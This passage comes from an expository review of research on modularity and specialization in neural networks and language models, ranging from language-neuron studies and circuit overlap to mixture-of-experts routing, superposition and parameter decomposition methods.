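In people, damage confined to the brain's language regions often leaves arithmetic and other reasoning largely intact. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that language models show no such separation, because a model without its language units cannot process any task presented in words. In the 46-task study, however, disturbing the language neurons lowered accuracy in the other domains by only half a point.

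One of the two studies compared sentences with non-words, which selects units involved in processing English in general. The other compared "keys" with "key", which selects neurons that determine one grammatical choice, because anything needed to read both prompts cancels out. A model could therefore have separate neurons for grammatical choices while using the same units to read text in every domain.

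Han and colleagues argue from this resemblance to the brain that specialization may be a general property of intelligent systems. Brains save energy by keeping most neurons inactive, which could explain their specialization, but nothing in a language model's training penalizes the number of active neurons. However, language models learn from text that people wrote, so the two kinds of system aren't independent, which weakens the argument. The researchers also matched many tasks to brain networks based on what those networks generally do, without brain recordings for those tasks.

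*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* reports that language models lack the highly localized specialization of some biological systems. It compares the more distributed organization of their skills to that in the brains of birds and small mammals.

### Circuits that include attention

The 46-task study covers MLP neurons but not attention heads. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using a more accurate version of attribution patching. For each task, they kept the smallest set of top-ranked connections that recovered at least 85 percent of the model's performance when everything outside the set received activations from an altered prompt.

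Their ten main tasks tested a distinction from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023). Formal competence means getting the form of language right, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The paper identifies it with the computations in the human language network. Functional competence means using language to achieve something, which can require reasoning or knowledge of the world. Naming the capital of France is a functional task.

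Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits in two ways. One was Jaccard overlap. The other, cross-task faithfulness, is the share of the model's performance on one task that another task's circuit can recover:

F = (m_C − m_∅)/(m − m_∅)

Here m is the full model's performance, m_C is the performance of the other task's circuit, and m_∅ is the performance when the full model receives the altered prompt. The table gives the median for each kind of pair.

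| Pair of tasks | Overlap of connections | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The overlaps give little support for a single language module, because formal tasks shared hardly more connections with one another than with functional tasks. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, which are almost the same task. Clustering the tasks by cross-task faithfulness did put all five formal tasks in a group of their own, but a typical formal circuit recovered only 11 percent of the performance on another formal task.

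The two measures can give different results because overlap counts every connection equally, even if a few account for most of a circuit's performance. Two circuits may share just those few and so perform each other's tasks fairly well despite a low overlap.

Every circuit also included every MLP block, and most of the connections shared by all tasks ran from one MLP block to another, throughout the depth of the model. Different tasks could still use different neurons, since each block contains thousands of them, but any division between tasks must be within each block rather than between blocks.

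### From top neurons to modules

How sharply the neurons divide between tasks depends on how many are counted as belonging to each task. Han and colleagues repeated their comparison with four cut-offs. The fourth column gives the overlap expected between random sets of the same size.

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Random sets | Within ÷ across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
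| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 5.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 4.3 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 2.1 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 1.4 |

Larger sets overlap more by chance, but chance explains only about a quarter of the 10.2 percent overlap at the widest cut-off, and most of the rest is real sharing. The ablations followed the same trend in Qwen2.5-32B. Ablating the top 5 percent of neurons lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within domains and by 16.6 points across them. Each task therefore appears to rely on a small, fairly specialized core of neurons and many less important ones that serve several domains.

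The study doesn't show that the core is enough to perform the task. When Hanna and colleagues built circuits from individual neurons in smaller models, they needed a much larger part of the model to recover 85 percent of its performance. These circuits were closer in size to circuits of whole heads and blocks, which took up roughly 25 percent of the model, than to circuits of connections, which took up 1 to 3 percent. A set of neurons that could perform a task by itself would probably have to include far more than the top 0.1 percent, and at that size the domains share many neurons.

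Comparing paired prompts can also miss neurons that several domains share. Neuron C influences the choice of verb, but its attribution is zero because it is equally active in both prompts. If every domain depended on neurons like C, those neurons would not appear in any task's top set, and the measured overlap would stay low. Replacing their activations with those from the alternative prompt would miss them too, because the values are identical. Setting their activations to zero could reveal their importance, but only if the researchers had selected them for ablation.

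Scoring neurons only at the last position before the answer also leaves out what happens at earlier words. In a long problem, much of the computation may happen there, with attention heads carrying the results forward. Two tasks could use the same neurons at those earlier words and differ only in the final step.

Even two tasks with no neurons in common could depend on each other's neurons. In the imaginary adder, the group that adds the digits shares no neurons with the groups that recognize them, but it cannot work without their output. Han and colleagues expect similar dependence in language models. For example, predicting the next word at the end of a detective novel can require deduction, a grasp of motives and knowledge of how a bullet travels, combined with knowledge of the language. They suggest that language neurons in early layers prepare the input for reasoning neurons in later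 layers.

Jaccard overlap does not measure how much one domain's neurons influence another's. To judge whether the domains are structurally separate, researchers would have to compare the connections between two domains' top neurons with the connections between random neurons from the same layers. They could also change the activity of one domain's neurons and measure how much the activity of the other's neurons changes.

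## Whether separated connections produce specialized modules

Some researchers build or train a network with little connection between its parts, then check whether the parts specialize, instead of looking for separate parts in finished language models. If separation reliably produced specialization, a low n-cut would be good evidence that the parts have distinct functions.

### Two halves and a controlled number of connections

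Béna and Goodman designed their 2021 experiment to make specialization easy. Each network had two halves of 100 recurrent neurons, with dense connections inside each half. Each half received its own handwritten digit for five time steps. The network had to return one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. The halves therefore had to communicate, but one bit was enough, since each could recognize its own digit and pass on only whether it was odd.

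The experimenters controlled p, the fraction of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction that the network could use. For two equal halves, Newman and Girvan's modularity score is then

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

which runs from 0 with every connection present to almost 0.5 with a single one.

They measured specialization in three ways. In the first, each half's output passed through a bottleneck of five neurons, and they retrained only the weights after the bottleneck to name one of the digits. Five neurons can carry the identity of a digit but not much of the image, so this avoids the earlier problem of an output layer that reads digits from random weights. The second measure trained a weight mask that kept 5 percent of the weights to name one digit, and counted how many of those weights lay in each half. The third compared a half's activity on pairs of examples that shared one digit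 and differed in the other. If M is a half's result on any of these measures, its specialization is

(M_own − M_other) / (M_own + M_other)

where "own" and "other" refer to the two digits. The table shows how the results changed with the number of connections. The third column is the share of a half's connections that lead to or from the other half.

| Connections in each direction | Q | Share that cross | Specialization |
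|---|---|---|---|
| 1,765 | 0.35 | 15% | Little or none |
| 1,100 | 0.40 | 10% | Substantial only on the mask measure |
| 100 | 0.49 | 1% | Starts to rise on the other two |
| 1 | 0.4999 | 0.01% | High on all three |

A Q of 0.35 falls within the range that Newman and Girvan gave for networks with real communities, yet the halves were hardly specialized. Groups in ordinary trained networks are much less separated than these halves. In the six ImageNet classifiers, between 24 and 66 percent of the groups' connection weight went to other groups. The comparison is rough because those networks had 12 groups instead of two, but all of them are far above 1 percent.

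The task helps explain why the threshold is so extreme. The halves need to exchange only one bit, but a hundred connections can carry far more, and the loss does not penalize a half for sending all its information about its digit. Béna and Goodman suggest that the threshold might move if the task required more communication.

### Scarce neurons and correlated inputs

Specialization also depends on the design of the output layer. In the 2021 networks, each half produced its own answer, and the network used the more confident one. A half that can recognize both digits can answer every time, so this design encourages each half to learn both. In the journal version, Béna and Goodman compared it with a single output layer shared by both halves. The shared layer made the halves more specialized in general and reduced the need for extreme constraints. The finding that only extreme sparsity works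 therefore depends partly on the use of competing outputs. With competing outputs, one half often played the main role in determining the answer while the other supplied context. Measures based on recognizing digits do not detect this form of division of labour.

The journal version used halves of 25 neurons each, just enough to do the task. It replaced the first two measures with a separate network trained to read each digit from one half's activity, and with an ablation test that removes one half's activity from the input of a network that reads both. With competing outputs, specialization was still weak at Q above 0.4 and rose sharply only near the maximum Q.

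Béna and Goodman then varied the size of the halves, the number of connections between them and the correlation between the digits. Having few neurons or connections encouraged specialization, but which of the two mattered more depended on the inputs. When each half received only its own digit, specialization depended mainly on the number of connections, because information about the other digit could arrive only through them. When both halves received both digits, the number of neurons mattered most, and specialization appeared when a half became too small to recognize both digits by itself.

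This makes it hard to predict what happens in a large language model. Such a model has billions of weights, but it may still be short of capacity because it has far more to learn than two digits.

Correlation between the two digits reduced specialization. If the digits are usually equal, recognizing one usually identifies the other, so dividing the work between the halves has less benefit. Drawing the two inputs from separate sets of letters increased specialization.

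Specialization also changed while the network was running. With many connections, it collapsed as soon as the halves began to communicate. When one digit appeared before the other, both halves specialized in the first digit, and the half whose own digit came later switched to it when it appeared. A measurement at one moment can therefore miss a division of labour that existed a few steps earlier.

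### Training ordinary designs to separate

Béna and Goodman fixed the boundary in advance by removing connections. Filan and colleagues tried two versions of a milder approach, which keeps every connection available but encourages separation during training.

The method that needs less computation changes only the starting weights. It gives each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, then multiplies the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. The average size of the weights stays the same, because about nine tenths of the connections join different tags. Training then proceeds as usual. In pruned MLPs, this lowered the n-cut on MNIST from 8.88 to the 5.75 mentioned earlier. On Fashion-MNIST, it lowered the n-cut from 8.69 to 6.27, again without a loss of accuracy.

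The same initialization method had little effect in convolutional networks. The n-cut of small pruned networks trained on MNIST fell only from 10.46 to 10.15, and their shuffled copies still scored lower. But Filan and colleagues also used less extreme scaling there, multiplying same-tag weights by 2.8 and the others by 0.8. Same-tag weights therefore started 3.5 times as large as the others, compared with 7.7 times in the MLPs, so the architecture may not fully explain the smaller effect.

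The other method adds a penalty to the loss throughout training. Graphs with small eigenvalues divide well, so Filan and colleagues penalized the second, third and fourth eigenvalues. To stop a network from lowering these just by rescaling its neurons, they first scaled the weights into each hidden neuron to a standard length and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate. They tested the penalty only on an MLP with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. The table gives averages over ten networks.

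| Training | N-cut of network | Average n-cut of copies | Networks below all 50 copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| No penalty, pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Penalty, pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

After pruning, the penalty raised the error rate from 6.6 to 10.4 percent, though Filan and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small. Starting from clustered weights looks like the better method for MLPs, since it did not reduce accuracy.

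These experiments measured separation and accuracy, but not what each group does. The groups in the clustered starting weights were chosen at random, without regard to the task. Training may have given them distinct functions afterwards, but a low n-cut does not show that it did.

#### Separated clusters and smaller circuits

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, trained for separation and then tested the clusters' functions. They divide the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix into k clusters and calculate

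C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

C is 1 when no weight connects different clusters. If the weights are unrelated to the clusters and the k clusters are equal in size, C is about 1/k.

For ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10, spectral clustering into two clusters gave a C of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. This is even less separation than it seems, because C uses squared weights, and squaring exaggerates the differences between them. With two equal clusters, a typical weight within a cluster would need to be only 22 percent larger than one between clusters to produce this score. Unequal clusters could produce the same score with no separation. For example, if one cluster had three quarters of the neurons on each side, uniform weights would give a C of 0.625.

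Golechha and colleagues subtracted a multiple of C from the loss so that training would increase C. They assigned neurons to blocks of equal size before training, because finding better clusters first made no lasting difference. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly even with every part fully divided into clusters.

They then ran the CIFAR-10 network with one cluster switched off, and again with only one switched on. One of the four clusters was necessary and sufficient for recognizing deer, and another for trucks. They first took this as evidence that training for separation produces specialized clusters. In a revised version of the paper, they concluded that the separated models were no more specialized than ordinary ones, although their circuits were still smaller.

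The revision is unsurprising given the weaknesses in the early evidence. The class-by-class results came from a separated network, and an ordinary network divided into four blocks might also lose more accuracy on some classes than on others. The GPT-2 experiment did include an ordinary model with the same fine-tuning. Most predictions in the separated model needed only one or two of four clusters, while many in the ordinary model needed three or four. But a cluster can work alone without being specialized, as in the imaginary adder made of two complete halves. Switching off three clusters also disturbs the remaining one less when few connections link it to the others, whatever each cluster does.

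Golechha and colleagues removed connections one by one to find the part of a CIFAR-10 network needed for each class. These circuits had on average 61 percent more parameters in ordinary networks than in clustered ones. Separating the clusters explains some of this difference by itself. If four equal clusters are fully separate, three quarters of the weights in the divided layers are close to zero, and the search can delete them without harming performance. Smaller circuits are still easier to study, but they can occur even if the clusters do not have different jobs.

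### When separate neurons use less energy

Separation between groups of neurons does not determine which variables each neuron encodes. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) derived a condition under which neurons divide up the input variables without any imposed boundary. They call a code modular if each neuron depends on at most one variable, which is a form of functional specialization.

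Their basic model is a linear network that has to encode its input variables well enough to recover them exactly. Activations cannot be negative, and the network minimizes energy, which is the average squared activation plus a penalty on the squared weights. Brains have similar limits, since firing rates cannot be negative and activity uses energy.

Suppose two variables, s₁ and s₂, each range from −1 to 1, average zero and have no correlation. One neuron in a larger network could mix them:

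z = s₁ + s₂ + b

or two neurons could carry them separately:

z₁ = s₁ + b₁ and z₂ = s₂ + b₂

The biases b, b₁ and b₂ have to be just large enough to keep the activations from going negative. The variation in s₁ and s₂ adds the same energy whether they are mixed or separate, so mixing uses less energy exactly when b² < b₁² + b₂². Each separate neuron needs a bias of 1, so b₁² + b₂² = 2. The mixed neuron's bias, b, depends on how low s₁ + s₂ can go.

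| Pairs (s₁, s₂) that occur equally often | Lowest sum | b² | b₁² + b₂² | Cheaper code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 1) | −2 | 4 | 2 | Separate |
| (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, −1), (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | 2 | Mixed |

In the first dataset, both variables can reach their minimum together, so the mixed neuron needs a large bias. In the second, they never reach it together, and mixing saves energy. The variables are uncorrelated in both cases, so correlation cannot account for the difference.

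Dorrell and colleagues prove an exact condition for any number of variables. For two variables with averages of zero, the best code is modular if and only if, for all nonzero w₁ and w₂,

(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

where ⟨s₁s₂⟩ is the average product, and the sign of each variable is chosen so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. The condition always holds if every combination of extreme values occurs, however rarely. For example, suppose s₁ and s₂ are always −1 or 1 and are equal 99 percent of the time. Their average product is 0.98. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, the left side is 4 − 1.96 = 2.04 and the right side is 2, so even these two variables get separate neurons.

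This seems to contradict Béna and Goodman's finding that correlated digits prevent specialization. The results probably differ because Dorrell and colleagues required exact recovery, which gives a rare combination as much influence on the biases as a common one. When they let the network give up some accuracy to use less energy, it ignored very improbable combinations. A network trained on pairs of digits that are nearly always identical can likewise get the few exceptions wrong with little loss of accuracy.

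Nonlinear networks followed the same pattern in practice. One network took images with a single bright pixel as input and output the pixel's region and its position within that region. Removing combinations at the corners of the range made neurons mix the two variables, but removing those on the diagonal did not. For the same amount of shared information between the variables, correlations that left the corners intact caused less mixing than removing the corners did. Recurrent networks and an image autoencoder gave similar results.

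But even when the variables were independent, the pixel network separated them only under the energy constraints. Ordinary training includes some of these constraints, since ReLU activations cannot be negative and developers often penalize large weights. It usually lacks the penalty on activity that drives separation in the linear theory. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect specialized neurons in some networks, but not in language models generally.

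Researchers can also underestimate specialization when they overlook a variable that the network encodes. Dorrell and colleagues trained a recurrent network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded just one object. Because of the correlation, an experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would see the neurons for the third appear to respond to a mixture of those two. Similarly, a neuron that seems to serve several tasks may encode a single variable that the researcher has not measured.

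### Do built-in experts specialize?

Mixture-of-experts models, in which a router selects a few experts for each input, are a much larger-scale test of separation. The architecture fixes the boundaries between experts, so the remaining question is whether those boundaries correspond to subjects, particular words or nothing recognizable.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found that a typical expert covers many unrelated things. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it. They then sorted descriptions of these features by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert devoted to one subject would have all 20 features in one cluster. On average, an expert's features were spread across 11.3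 clusters in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the smaller OLMoE, each measured in a single late layer.

Randomly chosen features would fall into about 16.6 clusters, so the experts had some coherence. But that baseline assumes the clusters are the same size. If the sizes differed, random features would share clusters more often, and the experts' advantage over chance would be smaller.

Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons for such mixtures. First, features from unrelated subjects rarely occur together, so they can share an expert with little interference. Second, developers commonly add a loss term that makes the router use all experts about equally, so if a batch covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts. The second reason fits OLMoE less well, because its batches contained four million tokens (words or word pieces), enough to cover many subjects.

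Routing can also depend more on individual words than on their subject. *The Expert Strikes Back* therefore scores specialization against the mix of words that reaches the whole layer, so that an expert doesn't count as specialized just for processing common words often. It also measures which words an expert receives separately from which words its output makes more likely, since an expert could receive a broad mix and still have a narrow effect, or the reverse.

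#### Specialized neurons inside mixed experts

The most detailed measurement looks inside the experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied six models on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. They scored each neuron by

importance = ‖w_out‖ × √(Σ (p × a)²)

where a is the neuron's activation, p is the weight the router gives its expert (zero if the expert is not selected), w_out is the neuron's outgoing weights and the sum covers all tokens in the sample. A neuron scores highly if it adds a lot to the layer's output on that kind of text.

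They selected the top 6.25 percent of neurons in each layer. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, depending on the model, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 percent. Random sets would share about 6 percent. The samples of the same kind came from the same collections, so their overlap is closer to a repeat measurement than to a comparison of two different tasks in one subject. Text format also mattered. Within the same subject or language, free-form and multiple-choice text shared only about 35 percent of their top neurons, averaged over several cut-offs.

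These neurons were unevenly distributed among the experts. For a typical kind of text, 13 to 23 percent of experts held an unusually large share of the neurons important only for that kind. Together, these experts contained 66 to 83 percent of such neurons. The router was also biased toward them for the matching text, by 4 to 26 percentage points of its selections. Each expert still held neurons for several kinds of text.

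The result helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. Researchers who count the router's choices will see some preference for subjects, but they usually won't find an expert with a single subject if they look for one. Words common to every subject account for some of the sharing across subjects, as the word-based explanation predicts. But when Zhou and colleagues examined only those words, most of the gap between same-subject and cross-subject overlap remained.

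The score itself produces part of the pattern, because neurons in frequently selected experts accumulate more importance. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often the router used each expert, the link between an expert's neurons and the router's preferences remained in every model but weakened. Median correlations fell from between 0.37 and 0.67 to between 0.16 and 0.38.

Developers can make experts specialize more clearly by subject if they train for it directly. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) added a training objective that pushes the router to handle different subjects differently. In a 15-billion-parameter model, experts trained without this objective received a fairly even mixture of three broad kinds of text, while many trained with it received mostly one kind. The architecture separated the experts equally in both cases.

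## Why neurons may be the wrong unit for finding modules

Most of the measures so far divide a network into groups of neurons or individual weights. But different weights can compute the same function, and one neuron can carry several unrelated signals, so modules may not match these groups. Some researchers have therefore switched to other units, first directions in the joint activity of many neurons and later parts of whole weight matrices.

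### One function, many scores

Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights can change the graph without changing the network's outputs. In the six-neuron network, multiplying h₁'s incoming weights by 10 changes them from 3 and 1 to 30 and 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes them from 3 and 1 to 0.3 and 0.1. The edges between the two original groups now have a total weight of 12.1, and the groups have volumes of 72.7 and 24.1. The n-cut of the same partition therefore rises from 0.50 to 12.1/72.7 + 12.1/24.1, or about 0.67. The last row of the table shows the result of also dividing h₂'s incoming weights by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10.

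| Version of the network | N-cut of {x₁, h₁, y₁} and {x₂, h₂, y₂} | N-cut of {x₁, x₂, h₁} and {h₂, y₁, y₂} |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| h₁ rescaled | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| h₁ and h₂ rescaled in opposite directions | 0.50 | 0.02 |

All three networks compute the same function. The last one has an n-cut of 0.02, so it looks almost perfectly modular, but everything that reaches its outputs passes through connections that add almost nothing to the score.

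Trained networks are unlikely to be this lopsided, especially with an L2 penalty, which is smallest when a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal sums of squares. But training to lower the n-cut would encourage this kind of rescaling. Alongside their clusterability penalty, Filan and colleagues normalized each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias to a combined length of √2, which would turn all three versions in the table into the same network.

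Normalization does not remove every arbitrary choice. Suppose the inputs to the original six-neuron network are always positive, so both hidden neurons are always active. The outputs are then y₁ = 10x₁ + 6x₂ and y₂ = 6x₁ + 10x₂. A network in which h₁ copies x₁ and h₂ copies x₂, with outgoing weights of 10 and 6, gives the same outputs. After normalization, the original partition scores 0.50 in the original network and 0.67 in the copying network.

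*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes several such freedoms. One arises when neurons are active on the same inputs, as in this example. Others arise when some activations in a layer are combinations of other activations, or when a layer affects the output in fewer ways than it has neurons. The paper proposes describing a network in a form that stays the same under all these changes.

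They also argue that these freedoms make training more likely to produce modular networks. Consider a loss of w₁²w₂², where w₁ and w₂ are two weights that both start at zero. Either weight can change without raising the loss, but not both at once. This conflict cannot arise between weights in modules that do not interact, so a modular network tends to have more ways to vary its weights without changing its function. According to singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning in models such as neural networks, training is biased towards solutions with more of this freedom. The argument assumes that all else is equal, but a task might have no good modular solution, or modularity might reduce the network's freedom in some other way.

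### Superposition

Neurons can also be a poor unit because a network can represent more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property of the input, such as whether a text is in German. In superposition, a network stores many features as overlapping directions in the activity of fewer neurons.

A network with two hidden neurons can represent three features as follows. The hidden neurons have no ReLU, so their activations can be negative.

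| Feature present | Activation of neuron A | Activation of neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Each output neuron weights the two activations by its own feature's row in the table, adds them up and applies a ReLU. If only feature 2 is present, its output gets 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The other two outputs get −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero. The network therefore recovers any single feature perfectly. If two features are present together, both come out at half strength, and if all three are, they cancel out. The arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together. Networks trained on such data learn it, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes how the features' directions can form regular polygons.

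This network has three separate mechanisms, each of which copies one feature from input to output. No partition of its neurons can separate all three, because it has only two hidden neurons. Ablation is also misleading, because silencing neuron A eliminates feature 1 and weakens features 2 and 3 to 0.75, so all three seem to depend on a shared part. Researchers who compared top neurons across tasks could likewise mistake shared neurons for a shared computation.

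Neurons can still be useful in practice despite superposition. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do, and they used neurons to trace circuits. This weakens the case for abandoning neurons, but sparsity within one task is not enough to show that tasks are separate, because the few neurons that one behaviour depends on may each contribute to many others.

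Researchers can also try to make neurons a better unit during training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* restricts the number of nonzero weights in its models, and the neurons in their circuits often correspond to natural concepts. However, this restriction makes the models less capable, and the result does not show how ordinary models are organized.

### Measuring information instead of weights

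Weight graphs also don't show how much information a connection carries. If a neuron registers only whether a signal is above zero, it receives at most one bit per input, however large the weight is. It receives the full bit if the signal is above zero for half of the inputs, but only 0.47 bits if the signal is above zero for nine inputs in ten. The bias helps set that threshold, and the graphs leave out biases.

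A natural alternative is mutual information, the number of bits that one part's activity reveals about another's:

I(B; C) = Σ P(b, c) log₂ [P(b, c) / (P(b) P(c))]

Here b and c are the possible states of parts B and C. This measure is also misleading when inputs are correlated. If one part counts the ducks in a picture and a completely separate part counts the shadows, their mutual information will be high because ducks cast shadows.

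Subtracting the information that both parts share with the input does not solve this. Every activation in an ordinary network is determined by the input, so nothing would remain even if one part did a long calculation and passed the result to the other. What matters is whether C would change if B did. One can test this by setting B to different values regardless of the input and recording how C responds:

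I(B → C) = Σ P(b) P(c | do(B = b)) log₂ [P(c | do(B = b)) / P(c)]

The expression do(B = b) means the experimenter forces B into state b. P(b) is how often B takes that state naturally, and P(c) is how often C takes state c across all the interventions. For example, suppose the input X is a random bit that B always copies.

| What C computes | Mutual information of B and C | Information from B to C under intervention |
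|---|---|---|
| A copy of X | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| A copy of B | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Whether B differs from X | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The intervention correctly distinguishes the first two cases. It fails in the third, where B affects C only in combination with X. C is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever value B is forced to take, so the formula detects no influence. A complete measure would have to include such combined effects.

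To find modules, one would look for the partition whose groups exchange the least information, then compare that amount with the average over many partitions. The comparison would need a correction for small groups, which exchange little information anyway. In a large network, one could sample partitions and narrow the search with a measure that takes less compute.

#### Objections to the information measure

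One objection is that the probabilities are hard to estimate when parts have many neurons. For single neurons, we can avoid estimation by counting how often each state occurs in the training data, since that is the distribution the network learned from. But large groups have too many possible states for this to work. If we sort each neuron's activations into ten levels, a group of ten neurons has ten billion possible states. Almost every example would produce its own state, and even a slight influence of one group on another could look like a large exchange of information.

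Forcing B to arbitrary values can also put the network into states it never normally enters, as ablation does. One could instead train a second network to predict C's activity from B's, but that would measure correlation again, and the result could depend on which part predicts the other. Algorithms that infer causes from correlations recover only some of the causal links.

The measure also does not specify what the parts should be. If they are groups of neurons, the three mechanisms in the superposition example will count as entangled, just as they do under the n-cut.

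### The local interaction basis

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) replaces neurons with directions in each layer's activity. The method first finds the directions along which the activity varies, discards those with almost no variation, and rescales the rest so that the activity varies equally along each. This cancels the rescaling of single neurons that changed the n-cut.

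The method then works backwards from the output, calculating for each layer how much a small change in any direction would affect every feature of the next layer. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to rotate the directions so that each should affect as few of the next layer's features as possible. It then drops directions that have no effect and scales the rest by their importance.

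The resulting features become the nodes of a graph, whose edges measure how strongly one feature influences another on real data. To find modules, the researchers search for a partition with a high Q, using the logarithms of the edge weights. They take logarithms because they want parts that exchange few variables, and this makes the number of connections matter more than their strength.

The method worked partly in small networks. The researchers tested it on five transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, a task that such networks solve with waves of several frequencies. In one model, the modules mostly separated the frequencies, but the researchers had picked that model because its result was the clearest, and they had tuned the search for it. The modules were less clear in the other four models, and the researchers concluded that their search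 was unreliable.

They also trained MLPs on CIFAR-10, where 25 connections between each pair of adjacent layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. In every layer, the method found a single direction that was almost solely responsible for distinguishing animals from vehicles. The final layer's direction alone separated the two categories almost as well as the whole network did. Principal component analysis, which uses only the variation in activity, spread this distinction over several directions. Setting the animal-vehicle direction to its typical value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6 to 54.6 percent. Some gain is unsurprising because the intervention supplies part of the answer, but the result supports the researchers' interpretation of the direction.

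The method did not work well on language models. In GPT-2, the first four directions tracked a word's position in the text, but most of the others had no clear meaning. The researchers could remove 80 to 95 percent of the connections if they accepted a fairly large rise in the loss, but principal component analysis did almost as well. Superposition may be part of the reason, because the method assumes that a layer has no more features than neurons.

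### Dividing the weights into mechanisms

Parameter decomposition drops that assumption by dividing the weights instead of the activity. Mask training assigns each whole weight to a subtask, whereas parameter decomposition can split a single weight between several mechanisms. In the superposition example, the first weight matrix has three columns, one per feature. It is the sum of three matrices that each contain one of those columns and zeros elsewhere. When only feature 2 is present, the matrices for the other two features have no effect, so deleting them doesn't change the output.

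*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. The method treats all of a network's weights as one long vector. It looks for simple component vectors that add up to that vector, and tries to use as few of them as possible on each input. It has serious practical problems: each component needs as much memory as the whole network, and the researcher has to guess in advance how many components an input uses. It also estimates each component's importance from gradients, which can be inaccurate.

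*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* uses much smaller pieces. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each subcomponent responds to one direction in the incoming activity, v, and writes to one direction in the result, u. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Small additional networks learn to predict each subcomponent's causal importance g for a given input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). The method then multiplies each subcomponent by

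m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A necessary subcomponent always keeps its full strength, and an unimportant one gets a random strength. Training reduces the sum of three main quantities:

- the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents
- the difference between the original output and the output with random strengths
- the total importance, Σ gᵖ, for some positive power p

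Giving unimportant pieces random strengths, instead of deleting them, makes it harder for the method to produce mechanisms that the network doesn't have. If the method deleted them, it could create, for every training example, a separate piece that produced the right output but had nothing to do with the original computation. With random strengths, all the other pieces would be partly active and disrupt the output.

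#### Toy networks with known mechanisms

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on networks whose mechanisms they largely knew. One network stored five features in two neurons, a larger version of the example above. Of the 20 available subcomponents, exactly five had significant size, and each matched one column of the original matrix almost perfectly. The method did equally well with 40 features in ten neurons. The older method had recovered the right directions in these networks but made them about 10 percent too short.

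A harder test used a network with 50 neurons that had learned to compute 100 simple functions, one per input. The network spread each function over several neurons, so clustering the neurons could not have separated the functions. The method divided the incoming weights into 100 subcomponents, one per function. It also found 50 subcomponents in the outgoing weights, but these were all active together and effectively formed one shared mechanism. A network can therefore be divisible at one stage of a computation but not at the next.

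The method also found functions that were spread over two or three layers. But each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so researchers have to group the ones that work together. In the toy networks, they knew the right groups in advance.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes another way to divide the weights, called local loss landscape decomposition. It also looks for rarely used directions in the weights, but finds them by reconstructing gradients for individual examples.

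### From toy networks to a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq et al.) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition, makes two main changes. As well as using random strengths, it searches for the most damaging combination of strengths and trains the subcomponents to withstand it. It also penalizes subcomponents that are used often, to stop two unrelated mechanisms from sharing one subcomponent.

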